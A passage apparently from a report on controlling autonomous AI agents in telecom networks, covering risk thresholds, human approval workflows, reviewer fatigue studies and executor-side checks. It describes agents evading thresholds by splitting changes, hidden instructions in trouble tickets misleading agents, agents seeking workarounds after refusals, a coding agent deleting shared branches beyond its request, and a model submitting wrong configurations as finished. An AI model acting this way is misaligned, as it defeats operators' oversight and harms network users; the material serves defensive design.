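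The operator can also use its own records to correct the scale. If repairs that an agent rates at 95% turn out to be right 80% of the time, the system can treat a 95% rating as 80%. But this correction can't separate good repairs from bad ones when the agent gives them all the same rating.

### The repair time that autonomy saves

Letting an agent act without approval mostly saves time. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Automated to Autonomous*, measured this benefit for HANA, a system in which a supervisory agent passes faults to specialised agents. They tested it on three faults in a 5G core and compared it with engineers working by hand and with a script that followed fixed rules. The last column of the table is calculated by adding an assumed six-minute wait for approval. All times are in minutes.

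| Fault | Engineers | Script | HANA | HANA with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node that manages subscribers' access is unreachable | 36 | 17 | 5 | 11 |
| Connections between core programs run out | 14 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Session capacity alarm | 21 | 16 | 12 | 18 |

HANA cut repair time on the first fault by 86% compared with engineers, which is the paper's headline result. The cuts for the other two faults were 79% and 43%. Compared with the script, HANA saved 12 minutes on the first fault and four minutes on each of the others.

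Most of the time saved came from faster diagnosis. HANA diagnosed the first fault in three minutes, while the engineers took 30. An operator could keep this benefit and still have a person approve the repair. The whole process would then take 11 minutes instead of 36. For the two shorter repairs, approval would make HANA slower than the script but still faster than the engineers. The case for skipping approval is therefore strongest for quick, routine repairs where a mistake would do little harm.

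This evidence is thin. Wu and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each test or how often HANA chose the wrong repair, and p matters as much as speed. Three of the six authors work for AsiaInfo, which sells software to telecom operators.

### How many actions people can review

Even when each review is worthwhile, the operator may not have enough people to do them all. Suppose, again using invented figures, that agents propose 10,000 actions a day and the thresholds send 2% of them to a person. At six minutes each, those 200 reviews take 20 hours. If the share rises to 5%, the 500 reviews take 50 hours, or more than six eight-hour shifts. In this example, a small change in a threshold could more than double the staff required.

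The daily total also doesn't show how busy the worst hours are. If a storm damaged several sites and half of the 200 reviews arrived within an hour, those reviews would take ten hours of work. Most of the repairs would have to wait at a time when delay does the most harm.

Six minutes may also be too short. The experts in *CTBench* took 40 to 60 minutes per task, so repeating the diagnosis for 200 actions a day would take 133 to 200 hours. A reviewer with six minutes must rely on the evidence the agent supplies. But the best agent ran every check the experts considered necessary in only 13 of its 60 correct diagnoses, though this measure counted only the experts' exact commands. An operator that allows six minutes per review should therefore expect a lower d than one that allows an hour.

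### Calibration in shadow mode

An operator can estimate most of these quantities before it enforces a threshold. Sharma recommends doing this in shadow mode, where the system scores every proposed action and logs the decision it would have made, but blocks nothing. Because the system won't stop a dangerous command during this period, engineers should keep approving the agents' actions under their existing procedures.

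The trial should be long enough to include busy periods and planned maintenance. Engineers then judge a sample of the logged actions, including some with low scores, because the system may have underrated a dangerous action. Sharma's log records the score on each of the six dimensions, so the operator can recalculate the totals with different weights without repeating the trial.

The next table shows possible results for 10,000 actions a day. All the figures are invented, with d = 0.6 and c = €15 as before.

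| Score | Actions a day | p | L | Saving from each review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | 8,500 | 0.02% | €2,000 | €0.24 |
| 9 to 10.5 | 1,200 | 0.1% | €10,000 | €6 |
| 11 to 12.5 | 250 | 0.5% | €20,000 | €60 |
| 13 or more | 50 | 1% | €200,000 | €1,200 |

Review is worthwhile for scores of 11 and above, so the operator would set the threshold for human approval at 11. This would produce 300 reviews a day, or 30 hours of work. An operator with only 20 hours available could hire more reviewers, improve the agents or allow fewer kinds of action.

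Even if an operator sees no harm in n similar, independent actions, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 harmless actions, the rate could still be 0.3%, which is above the 0.125% limit for a €20,000 loss. Showing that the rate is below that limit would take about 2,400 harmless actions, and the limit for a €2 million loss would require about 240,000.

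The operator cannot set the threshold for very rare and damaging failures from a trial of reasonable length. It can instead insert commands that it knows to be dangerous, such as one that switches off the last emergency cell, and check whether the system flags them. It should do this on a digital twin or a test network, where a missed command does no harm.

Calibration also becomes harder once the operator enforces the thresholds. The operator never learns whether a rejected action would have caused harm, and small faults caused by unreviewed actions may go unnoticed. Regularly checking a random sample of unreviewed actions would keep the estimate of p up to date.

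### Who may change a threshold

One threshold rarely suits a whole network. Sharma allows separate policies for a kind of slice, a single agent or a type of action. The most specific policy applies, but he doesn't say which of the three is most specific. Suppose the policy for emergency slices requires approval for scores of 5 or more, while the policy for the energy-saving agent requires it only for scores of 11 or more. If that agent acts on an emergency slice, either policy could apply. The stricter one should apply, since at worst it adds an unnecessary review.

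Sharma requires operators to authenticate before changing any policy, and the system logs each change alongside the agents' actions. This should stop an agent, including a supervisory agent, from relaxing its own limits, but an engineer with valid credentials could still relax them alone. A second person should approve any change that loosens a threshold, and the log should show the old and new values, the reason, both people's names and the change's expiry date. Cheng and colleagues would write each rule as a structured record with an identifier and the action it triggers, which would make two versions easy to compare.

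People can also weaken a threshold by changing the settings used to calculate the score. With Sharma's weights, changing an agent's mode from autonomous to supervised takes one point off every score, even if nobody supervises the agent more closely. Relabelling an emergency slice as ordinary broadband takes off three points. The operator should require the same approval and logging for changes to these settings as for changes to the thresholds.

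### How thresholds go wrong

An agent can avoid a threshold by splitting a large change into small ones. In Sharma's design, an easily reversible change to one setting across a broadband network scores 10 and needs a validator's agreement. If an autonomous agent makes the same change one cell at a time, each command scores 7 and needs only a bounds check. The design counts repeated commands, but separately for each combination of agent, setting and target, so every new cell starts a new count.

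Repeated small changes to a single cell would score 1.5 points higher, but the total of 8.5 is still below the 9 that requires a validator. A limit on how fast the setting may change could stop these repeated changes. None of this requires a malicious agent, since a program might work through a list of cells in order. The system could prevent it by adding up all of an agent's changes to the same setting over a period, for example an hour, and scoring them as one action.

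Thresholds also go out of date when the model changes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, turning on the reasoning mode of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model they tried, reduced its pass rate from 85.2% to 73.8%. The share of runs in which it submitted a wrong configuration as finished rose from 3.3% to 9.8%, not counting runs it abandoned early. An operator that calibrated its thresholds before the switch would have underestimated p by a factor of three.

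*6G Needs Agents* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) reports similarly unexpected results from testing 21 small and medium-sized models and variants on a benchmark of reasoning about 6G networks. Compression, which reduces the memory a model needs, lowered the score of a Llama 3.2 model from 35.8% to 24.2% but raised that of a Granite 4 model from 46.0% to 54.4%. Since the effect is hard to predict, the operator should return an agent to shadow mode after any change to its model or settings. Changes in the network can also raise L, even if the agent stays the same. For example, a cell that was one of three covering an area may become the only one.

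A growing review queue creates a different kind of pressure, because the easiest way to shorten it is to raise the threshold. In the invented shadow-mode example, raising the threshold from 11 to 13 would cut review work from 30 hours a day to five. It would also let through about three harmful actions every four days that reviewers would have caught. The operator would save €3,750 a day in review costs but lose an average of €15,000 a day in damage. It would see the shorter queue immediately but might take longer to trace the damage.

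Before raising a threshold, a busy control room should give urgent repairs priority and leave energy-saving commands in the queue until the reviewers catch up, because delaying those commands does little harm. If it still has to raise the threshold, the change should expire automatically at the end of the shift, so that keeping it requires a new decision.

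## Requiring a human to approve

A threshold determines which actions need a person's approval. The operator also has to decide what that person sees, what an approval covers and what happens if nobody answers.

### When a person must decide

Telecom designs require human involvement in several cases, but they rarely require human approval. The first three cases in the table come from the NGMN Alliance and the other three from Sharma.

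| Case | What the design calls for | Firm or left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk step in a repair | A person approves the step, or watches and can stop it | Left to the operator |
| Critical change before deployment | Possibly an extra human approval or an automated certification | Left to the operator |
| Conflict that crosses domains or carries high risk | A supervisory agent or the operator's governance process decides, and engineers step in when necessary | Left to the operator |
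| The validator rejects an action in the high band | The system blocks the action and notifies the operator | Firm |
| The validator is uncertain or doesn't answer | The system delays the action, reduces its scope or escalates it | Left to the operator |
| No validator answers about a critical action | The system blocks the action and escalates it | Firm |

Only the last case always requires a human decision. After a rejection, the design has no step for a person to approve or overrule the verdict.

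The alliance wants operators to keep control of approval rules, business priorities and risk tolerance. Two operators could therefore both follow its report even if one requires human approval for every high-risk repair and the other only monitors such repairs.

Some guidance from outside telecoms is stricter. *Set Human Oversight*, a manual from HiveMQ, a supplier of industrial data software, grades actions as low, medium, high or critical risk. Under this guidance, critical actions should always require approval, while high-risk actions may run with less oversight once the agent has a long record that the operator trusts.

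*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets agents read data freely but recommends one reviewer even for low-risk changes. It recommends a stricter check for deleting data or sending messages outside the company. A telecom operator could hardly have someone review every low-risk change, because a network agent makes small changes all day.

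AWS also warns against letting a language model make the final decision on an action's risk if the model reads the same untrusted content as the agent. A malicious instruction hidden in a trouble ticket, for example, could lead both to treat a dangerous change as harmless. Fixed rules should make the final decision, as they do in Sharma's design.

### What the request must contain

The NGMN Alliance lists the interface between people and agents among the gaps in current standards. It finds that existing frameworks offer little guidance on how engineers receive escalations, or how they check, override and adjust a running agent's decisions. Many of the dashboards they would need don't exist yet. TM Forum has begun to specify new roles and processes, but the alliance fears that if the gaps remain, operators will improvise and end up with inconsistent safety practices.

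*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a basic sequence in which an agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. For a network change, that information should cover at least the five items below, illustrated with an invented request to lock the idle emergency cell.

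| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact change | Lock cell 12 at site 7 at 02:00 and change nothing else |
| Affected services | Ordinary broadband and the emergency slice, which no other cell carries in this area |
| Evidence | No traffic since 23:40; two of three validators object because of coverage |
| Simulated result | Lower energy use, but no emergency coverage over 3 square kilometres |
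| Way back | Unlock the cell; service returns after about four minutes |

An engineer who saw only the command and the traffic figure would have little reason to refuse. AWS calls giving reviewers so little information a common mistake and says they also need the data sources, the agent's reasoning and the possible consequences.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. The prompts showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A request to load a configuration template onto a router could hide a harmful change in the same way.

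*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, finds that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. It suggests drawing attention to important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has used. AWS recommends putting the main factors at the top of the approval request and storing the full record where the reviewer can open it.

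It also matters who writes the approval request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on commands from the company's coding agent. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead to a bad decision.

A human reviewer faces the same danger. AWS nonetheless wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, which can help them find a mistake in a diagnosis. An operator can show the reasoning and still guard against the danger by filling in the affected services, the simulated result and the rollback steps from its own systems, and placing the agent's argument below them, clearly labelled.

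The request must also make clear whether the change has already been made. HiveMQ's sample request for a supervised change reads "I adjusted the threshold", although according to the manual the agent is still waiting for a reply. An engineer who thought the change was already live might look for problems, find none and approve it.

### Who approves, and what the approval covers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that a reviewer have the expertise to judge the change and no personal interest in approving it. A manager whose bonus depends on energy savings, for example, shouldn't approve shutting down cells. If a repair crosses domains, a radio engineer may be able to judge the change in power but not the change to a core server. The operator would then need a second reviewer or someone with authority over both domains.

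The system must also tie each approval to one action. In one method that AWS describes, the workflow pauses and issues a token, a code that identifies the waiting task. The workflow resumes only after an approval application shows the request to the reviewer and returns the token with the decision. The application holds the credentials for this step, so the reviewer never handles them.

A token identifies the task but doesn't prove that the command is unchanged. If the reviewer approved a power reduction of 3 decibels and the agent then revised it to 6, the token might still match the waiting task. The system could catch the change by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved command and comparing it with the fingerprint of the command about to run. If the two differ, the command would go back for approval. If the reviewer edits the request, the system should fingerprint the edited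 version.

Approval of a general goal shouldn't count as approval of every way to reach it. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked its coding agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete the shared copies, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Similarly, a network agent told to "fix the interference" could lower the power of three neighbouring cells.

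For routine work, a reviewer can approve a pattern once and let matching actions run without further review. AWS would limit each approval to a specific command, range of settings or piece of equipment, and would let the operator revoke it. High-risk actions should either be ineligible for this kind of approval or need regular reconfirmation. Approving all future actions of one type, whatever their settings, would remove human oversight from them.

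People readily grant broad approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

A refusal should also make clear what it rules out. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way when someone denies their request. A network agent that couldn't lock the emergency cell might instead turn its power down to the minimum, with much the same effect on callers. The refusal should therefore rule out the effect, here the loss of emergency coverage. Anthropic also limits how often its coding agent can try again. After three blocked commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides.

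### How long an approval lasts

An approval can become unsafe before the agent uses it. Suppose that at 14:00 an engineer approves shutting down a cell because a neighbouring cell covers the same area. The neighbouring cell fails at 14:20. At 14:30 the agent carries out the shutdown exactly as approved, even though the neighbouring cell no longer provides the coverage that justified it.

A time limit on approvals reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Even with a 15-minute limit, the area would lose coverage if the neighbour failed five minutes after approval and the shutdown went ahead at ten minutes. Such a short limit would also rule out approving night-time maintenance in the afternoon. HiveMQ's settings limit how long an agent waits for an answer, not how long the answer stays valid.

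The system should therefore recheck the facts behind the approval just before it runs the command. For the cell, these would include the state of its neighbours, the slices it serves and any other changes under way. If any of these facts has changed, the request should go back to the engineer with the difference marked. This is quicker than a full review because the engineer has already judged the rest.

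The search for conflicting commands also needs repeating. Sharma designed his short queue of pending decisions for software checks. If a command waits ten minutes for a person's approval, a conflicting command could enter and leave the queue undetected in that time.

### When nobody answers

If nobody answers an approval request in time, the system can refuse the action, pass the request to someone else or go ahead without approval. HiveMQ's manual documents all the settings needed to compare these choices.

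HiveMQ's agents can run an action in one of three lanes. In the autonomous lane, the agent acts without asking. In the supervised lane, it asks for approval and waits. If no one responds in time, it continues, skips the action for now or cancels it, depending on the settings. In the controlled lane, which HiveMQ recommends for stopping a production line or deleting records, the agent should act only after explicit approval.

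The defaults are much more permissive than the recommendations. A new agent carries out every action without asking anyone. If an engineer turns on approval but doesn't specify what happens when nobody responds, the agent waits five minutes and then continues as if a person had approved.

The manual is also inconsistent about the controlled lane. It says the agent doesn't act if the time runs out, but it also says that the setting that ensures this is optional and that every lane continues by default. An engineer who relied on the lane's name could let a dangerous action run if nobody responds within five minutes.

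If an agent goes ahead unless someone objects within a few minutes, the human is "on the loop" (able to intervene) rather than "in the loop" (required to approve). This can be reasonable for a small, reversible change when delay would do more harm, such as restarting a program that has already failed. The log should still record that nobody approved the action.

When no reviewer responds, refusal is the safer default for most changes to a working network. AWS recommends it, and so did Soldani and colleagues in their design for Rakuten Mobile. But refusing an action isn't always safe. In HiveMQ's example, an agent asks to stop a production line after a failed quality check, and if nobody answers within ten minutes, the line keeps running. A telecom agent might similarly ask to isolate a router that is sending traffic to the wrong place. An exception for emergency measures, like the one in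 Soldani and colleagues' design, would cover such cases.

When a reviewer doesn't respond, AWS suggests escalating the request to a second reviewer or a manager before falling back to a safe default. Escalation needs a final time limit, or the action could wait indefinitely. An operator might give the engineer on duty five minutes and the engineer on call another five, then refuse the action.

Human approval is hardest to get at night. HiveMQ suggests alerting someone on call or running the agent only in staffed hours. It also suggests letting the agent continue after a short wait, but only with actions that are acceptable without approval. It advises against waiting longer than the interval between the agent's cycles, because requests would pile up. An agent that runs every five minutes and waits 15 minutes for an answer could have three requests about the same cell open at once.

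### Approving a whole plan

Wu's Internet-Draft suggests involving people at quality gates, which are checkpoints where the finished work of one stage of an agent's task must be good enough before the next stage begins. The idea comes from software development, where new code moves on to testing or release only if it meets set criteria. Quality gates differ from guardrails, which check what crosses a boundary, such as a single command on its way to the network.

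In a repair, human approval could come between planning and execution. The agents would first diagnose the fault, compare remedies and simulate the result. An engineer would then receive a complete plan and risk assessment, with one specific decision to make.

In the earlier conflict between the radio agent and the core agent, the plan might be to lower the cell's power, wait 15 minutes and move the subscribers only if the server is still overloaded. The engineer can see from the plan that the two repairs won't interfere, which might not be clear from two separate requests. The engineer can also use a plan to spot a network-wide change that an agent has split into many small commands.

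People seem to engage more with plans than with single commands. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command. These figures show that users are willing to disagree when a request gives them something to judge. They don't prove that users find more dangers in plans, because a user may reject a plan for solving the wrong problem.

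The technology for such gates is immature. Wu finds that no agent framework (software for building agents) offers quality gates as a named feature. Developers build them from more general functions, so a gate built in one framework won't work in another. A central control system can't identify why a gate sent a plan to a person, or take over the decision if that person is absent.

OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, has no way to mark a step as high-risk and waiting for approval. A supervisory agent that relied on its records could mistake a repair awaiting approval for a slow one and start another.

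An engineer who approves a plan also approves steps before the agent knows exactly how they will turn out. If lowering the power doesn't help, the agent may want to try something the engineer never saw. It should then submit a revised plan for approval.

### Control loops too fast for approval

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve them. The NGMN Alliance distinguishes slower radio optimisation from control loops that take between 10 milliseconds and one second. Such a loop would run between 360 and 36,000 times during a six-minute review. The traffic and interference that prompted the request would have passed long before an engineer approved it.

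Sharma's design doesn't even let other agents validate actions in these loops, because calling them takes too long. The fast controller compares each action with limits stored locally. An action that exceeds the limits, or isn't on the list of permitted actions, goes to the slower controller for the full check. The search for suspicious patterns happens only after the action has run, so it can alert engineers but can't prevent the first harmful change. Sharma acknowledges that this protects the network less than the full design does.

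People can still approve the limits. An engineer might spend an hour deciding how far and how often a controller may change a cell's power, and the controller could then make thousands of changes within those limits. The alliance expects a similar division of work, in which AI agents reason more slowly about complex decisions while specialised radio programs act quickly within a narrow scope.

### How well people review

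Approval protects the network only if reviewers notice bad requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers' attention can fade when agents work faster than people can check. Automation bias leads reviewers to trust the system too much and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. After repeated requests, they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills to judge the work. These problems can develop unnoticed long before anything fails.

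TeckNexus' *When AI Agents Diagnose and a Human Just Signs Off* applies the argument to telecoms. Nokia and Google Cloud's network agents diagnose a fault and propose the repair, and the engineer only approves or rejects the result. TeckNexus compares this to proofreading, which catches fewer errors than working through the problem from the start. It expects engineers to be careful at first but to relax after months of correct proposals, when they are least likely to catch a mistake that the agent presents confidently. The article has no data to support this, and the measurements below all come from software development.

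In the largest experiment, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

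The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The next table is calculated from the published totals.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row matters most for an operator that wants people to review whatever its automatic checks let through. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught only six, or about 5%. Adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers' overall rate of 13.6% therefore overstates how much they would have added to auto mode.

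The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing, so part of this decline could reflect differences between testers who saw few prompts and those who saw many.

These results favour the product Anthropic was promoting, and the testers had no stake in the code. A network engineer who receives one well-prepared request and knows that a mistake could cut off a town might do much better. But the early-session rate was already very low, which suggests that shortening the queue wouldn't be enough. In the earlier cost example for setting thresholds, a reviewer who caught 13.6% of harmful actions would save €13.60 per review, less than the €15 each review cost.

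Anthropic also compared real coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each one. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The rates are also a poor guide to how common such harm is overall, because they cover only flagged sessions.

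User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported cases of mishandled files, and in 80 of them people had let the agent act without asking. Some did so because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how reviewer fatigue would affect the choice of threshold. The simulation uses 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until reaching a set capacity. After that, each review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

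With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, the best result at that capacity. With a capacity of 50, the best result came from sending the riskiest 72% of actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through.

The pattern follows from Turan's assumption that reviewers tire, and no real reviewers took part. It is still a useful warning about lowering a threshold. With the extra requests, engineers may catch a few more dangerous actions, but they can also miss others that they would have caught in a shorter queue.

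### Approval or supervision by exception

Because manual review has worked poorly, some companies argue that people should instead set limits in advance and step in only when something unusual happens. Extreme Networks' *Beyond Human in the Loop* makes this case for network equipment, among other areas. In it, Brendan Bonner admits that he regularly clicks through approvals and treats trivial requests the same as critical ones. He would let agents act alone within enforceable limits and widen those limits as the agents prove reliable.

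Limits have advantages over reviewers. They apply to every action at any hour, stay equally strict however many checks they make, and leave engineers free to concentrate on the few cases that need judgement. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. This suggests that people can supervise actively without approving each action, although interrupting more often doesn't prove that they interrupt at the right moments.

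But supervision by exception depends on someone noticing the exception, and switching off the idle emergency cell would cause no traffic disruption to alert them. If an engineer must approve the change first, a line in the request about lost coverage could lead them to reject it.

Engineers may know things that no limit or database contains, for example that a seemingly unimportant cell will serve a festival the next day, or that a field crew is working on the link an agent plans to use as a backup. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though its business case rests on removing most approval prompts. Its automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the coding agent exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had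 consented to.

The choice depends partly on whether engineers would judge a few detailed requests much better than the testers judged a stream of commands. None of these studies measured that, so an operator shouldn't yet rely on approval alone to protect against a serious failure. The hard rule for the last emergency cell would be more dependable than an engineer who has to spot the danger.

Approval is most useful after such rules have been applied, for changes that are hard to reverse or could do harm without visible symptoms. Limits and supervision work better for changes that are easy to reverse and whose failures are quickly visible. For instance, an agent that balances traffic between two broadband cells can work within a permitted range while engineers watch for a rise in dropped calls.

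### Measuring the reviewers

An operator can test whether its engineers catch mistakes by planting bad requests among the real ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this because a missed error is direct evidence that judgement has weakened. As in Anthropic's experiment, the system must ensure that approving a planted request changes nothing. The planted errors should also vary, since reviewers who always see a missing emergency cell will learn to look only for that.

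A small number of planted requests gives only a rough estimate. If engineers catch 12 out of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Narrowing this range to about 10 percentage points either way would take more than 90 planted requests. A large operator could spread them over several months and compare day shifts with night shifts, or quiet periods with storms.

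The share of requests that engineers reject is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of the prompts from Anthropic's coding agent, up from the 93% reported in an earlier company article. If only 3% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would a careless one who rejected 3% at random. The operator therefore needs to check a sample of both approved and rejected requests to learn whether the decisions were right.

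Time per decision has similar limits. TeckNexus treats approval times that shrink towards zero as a warning sign, while Bonner cautions that approval time means little without context. Three seconds may be enough to approve a familiar restart, but it isn't enough to read a plan for 40 cells carefully. Comparing the time with the length and risk of the request would separate these cases, but it wouldn't show whether an engineer who left the request open for ten minutes was reading it.

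TeckNexus also suggests having engineers diagnose some faults before they see the agent's proposal. If an engineer and the agent disagree, the operator can find out which was right. This takes far longer than an ordinary review, but it measures the agent and the engineer together and helps engineers keep their diagnostic skills.

If the results worsen during a shift, the operator can rotate engineers to other tasks or send them fewer low-risk requests. It should also test whether the agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as signs of fatigue increase, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes. Such a change could mean that the agent has adapted to reviewers who no longer read closely.

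## Enforcing the limits, stopping an agent and undoing its changes

A threshold or an approval rule protects the network only if something prevents the agent from breaking it. The simplest way to impose a limit is in the agent's instructions, for example "never switch off the last cell that serves an emergency slice". But Wu points out that an instruction only shapes a model's behaviour and doesn't intercept anything. The agent can still send the command, so the limit holds only while the model follows the instruction.

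### Why the limit must sit outside the agent

A model may misread its instructions, or follow other instructions that it finds in a trouble ticket or a tool's output. An agent stuck in a reasoning loop may not respond to instructions at all. A separate program that controls access to the equipment avoids these weaknesses, because it can block a command regardless of what the agent has concluded.

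*Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents*, an Internet-Draft by Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026), separates the software that runs the agents from the software that manages them. The management software sets the rules, monitors the agents and sends emergency commands. The draft allows a supervisory agent to do this. Such an agent could restrain the domain agents, but it would still need limits that it can't change itself.

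Engineers in other fields already separate control from protection in this way. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) surveys runtime assurance, the practice of checking a system's safety while it operates. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs alongside a simpler one that takes over when the system detects unsafe behaviour. Later versions protect both systems controlled by neural networks and groups of agents in which each agent has its own safety mechanism.

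The survey finds that engineers have adapted these methods to telecom networks only to a limited extent. Telecom controllers work at different speeds, often on the same equipment, and one controller's safe action can undermine another's. It may also be hard to find a simple controller to fall back on. If an energy-saving agent misbehaves, a basic program can switch all the cells back on. A repair agent has no such obvious fallback, because the network was already faulty when the agent started.

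### From a proposal to the live network

The table traces a hypothetical request to lower a cell's power by 3 decibels. It combines checks from the NGMN Alliance with the steps in the Internet-Draft *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture for AI-driven Network Operations* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

| Stage | What happens | Problem it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | A guardrail checks the request for safety, validity and security | A ticket contains a hidden instruction to shut the cell down |
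| Permission and planning | The system checks the requester's permissions, and agents draft the change | The requester has authority only over the core |
| Policy engine | Software compares the plan with the operator's policies | The operator has forbidden changes during a festival |
| Digital twin | A simulation shows which services the change would affect | Homes at the edge of the cell would lose coverage |
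| Approval | An engineer accepts the plan or sends it back | A field crew is working on the neighbouring cell |
| Output check | A guardrail examines the final command | The command says 30 decibels instead of 3 |
| Execution | Another agent sends the configuration to the equipment | The equipment rejects the new value |
| Monitoring | Software watches the agent and the network, and can trigger a rollback | Dropped calls increase |

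The output check comes late because an agent can still invent a wrong command after the policy engine has made a sensible decision. A late check would also help in the draft by Wu and colleagues, where the agent that distributes the configuration may obtain network addresses from another agent after the engineer has approved the plan. The final configuration could then contain values that were absent from both the engineer's review and the twin. Comparing its fingerprint with that of the approved version would reveal any such change.

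In the same draft, the agent that interprets the request and plans the work also checks permissions, which leaves it to enforce its own limits. A separate program should do this check.

After a change, engineers today make test calls, monitor traffic and inspect the equipment's tables by hand. Automatic monitoring needs to include similar tests, because a test call would reveal a loss of emergency coverage that does not show up in traffic figures.

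### What a digital twin can miss

A twin predicts what a change is likely to do. Belter and Głąbowski distinguish this from deciding whether the system should allow the change under current conditions. Even a perfectly accurate prediction may not settle whether to allow it.

Suppose two agents each plan to switch off one of two neighbouring cells. Each agent tests its shutdown on a digital twin in which the other cell is still on. Both tests correctly show that coverage will survive one shutdown, but the area loses its signal if both go ahead. A more detailed twin wouldn't help unless it included the other agent's pending command.

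Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and rechecking the decision when one of them changes. The first shutdown would depend on the neighbouring cell staying on, so the system would hold any command to switch that neighbour off. This would also catch changes between test and execution.

The hard part is finding all the assumptions. A language model doesn't expose them in a form that other software can read, so the system would have to infer them from known constraints, the data the agent used and its past behaviour. The survey leaves open whether such a list would be complete, and the proposed design still needs to be tested in experiments.

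### A contract that the executing system checks

The last place to stop a bad command is the executor, the system that applies it to the network. In *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026) propose a contract, a fixed format for commands with rules that determine whether the executor runs, examines or rejects each one.

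| Part of the command | Contents |
|---|---|
| Change | Type of action, exact settings, target and resources affected |
| Timing | When the agent's network data was collected and when the command expires |
| Risk | The agent's own risk score, and whether the change is reversible, costly to reverse or irreversible |
| Way back | A reference to a rollback procedure |
| Conditions | Anything that must be true first, and whether the agent asks for more evidence |

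The executor rejects a command that is malformed, expired or based on data that is too old. The limit is 30 seconds for energy saving and 10 seconds for protecting a slice. The executor also rejects a reversible change without a valid rollback reference, which must be unexpired and unused, cover the right equipment, match the current policy version and name an available procedure.

Next, the executor calculates its own risk score, with these default weights:

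Risk = 0.3 × action + 0.3 × age of data + 0.2 × conflict + 0.2 × load

The action's value is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on its type. The other three values run from 0 to 1, and the one for data age is relative to the maximum allowed. For energy saving, the executor rejects a command that scores 0.80 or more. It immediately runs a command that scores 0.30 or less, provided there is no conflict, unmet condition or request for more evidence. The agent's own score must also be within 0.15 of the executor's.

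The remaining commands go to two verifiers, which are validators with access to extra evidence. Both must approve; a veto from either blocks the command, and any other disagreement sends it to a person. If there isn't enough time or bandwidth to fetch the evidence, the executor rejects the command unless it is a reversible change of moderate risk with no conflict or unmet condition.

This score has no term for the service at stake, so it can understate the risk of switching off the idle emergency cell. Putting a cell to sleep counts as 0.5. If the data is 10 seconds old and there is no load or conflict, the risk is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 10/30 = 0.25. The executor could therefore switch off the area's only emergency coverage without consulting either verifier. To prevent this, the operator would need to add a hard rule.

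The formula also omits reversibility, and irreversible changes need no rollback reference because they cannot be rolled back. This does little harm in the tests, where the only irreversible action is escalating a service problem. An operator that added a command to delete subscriber records would have to restrict it separately.

### What the tests of the contract found

Liu and colleagues tested the contract in simulations of energy saving and slice protection, each with 10,000 decisions. The table shows the energy-saving results. The counts per 1,000 proposals are calculated from the published rates.

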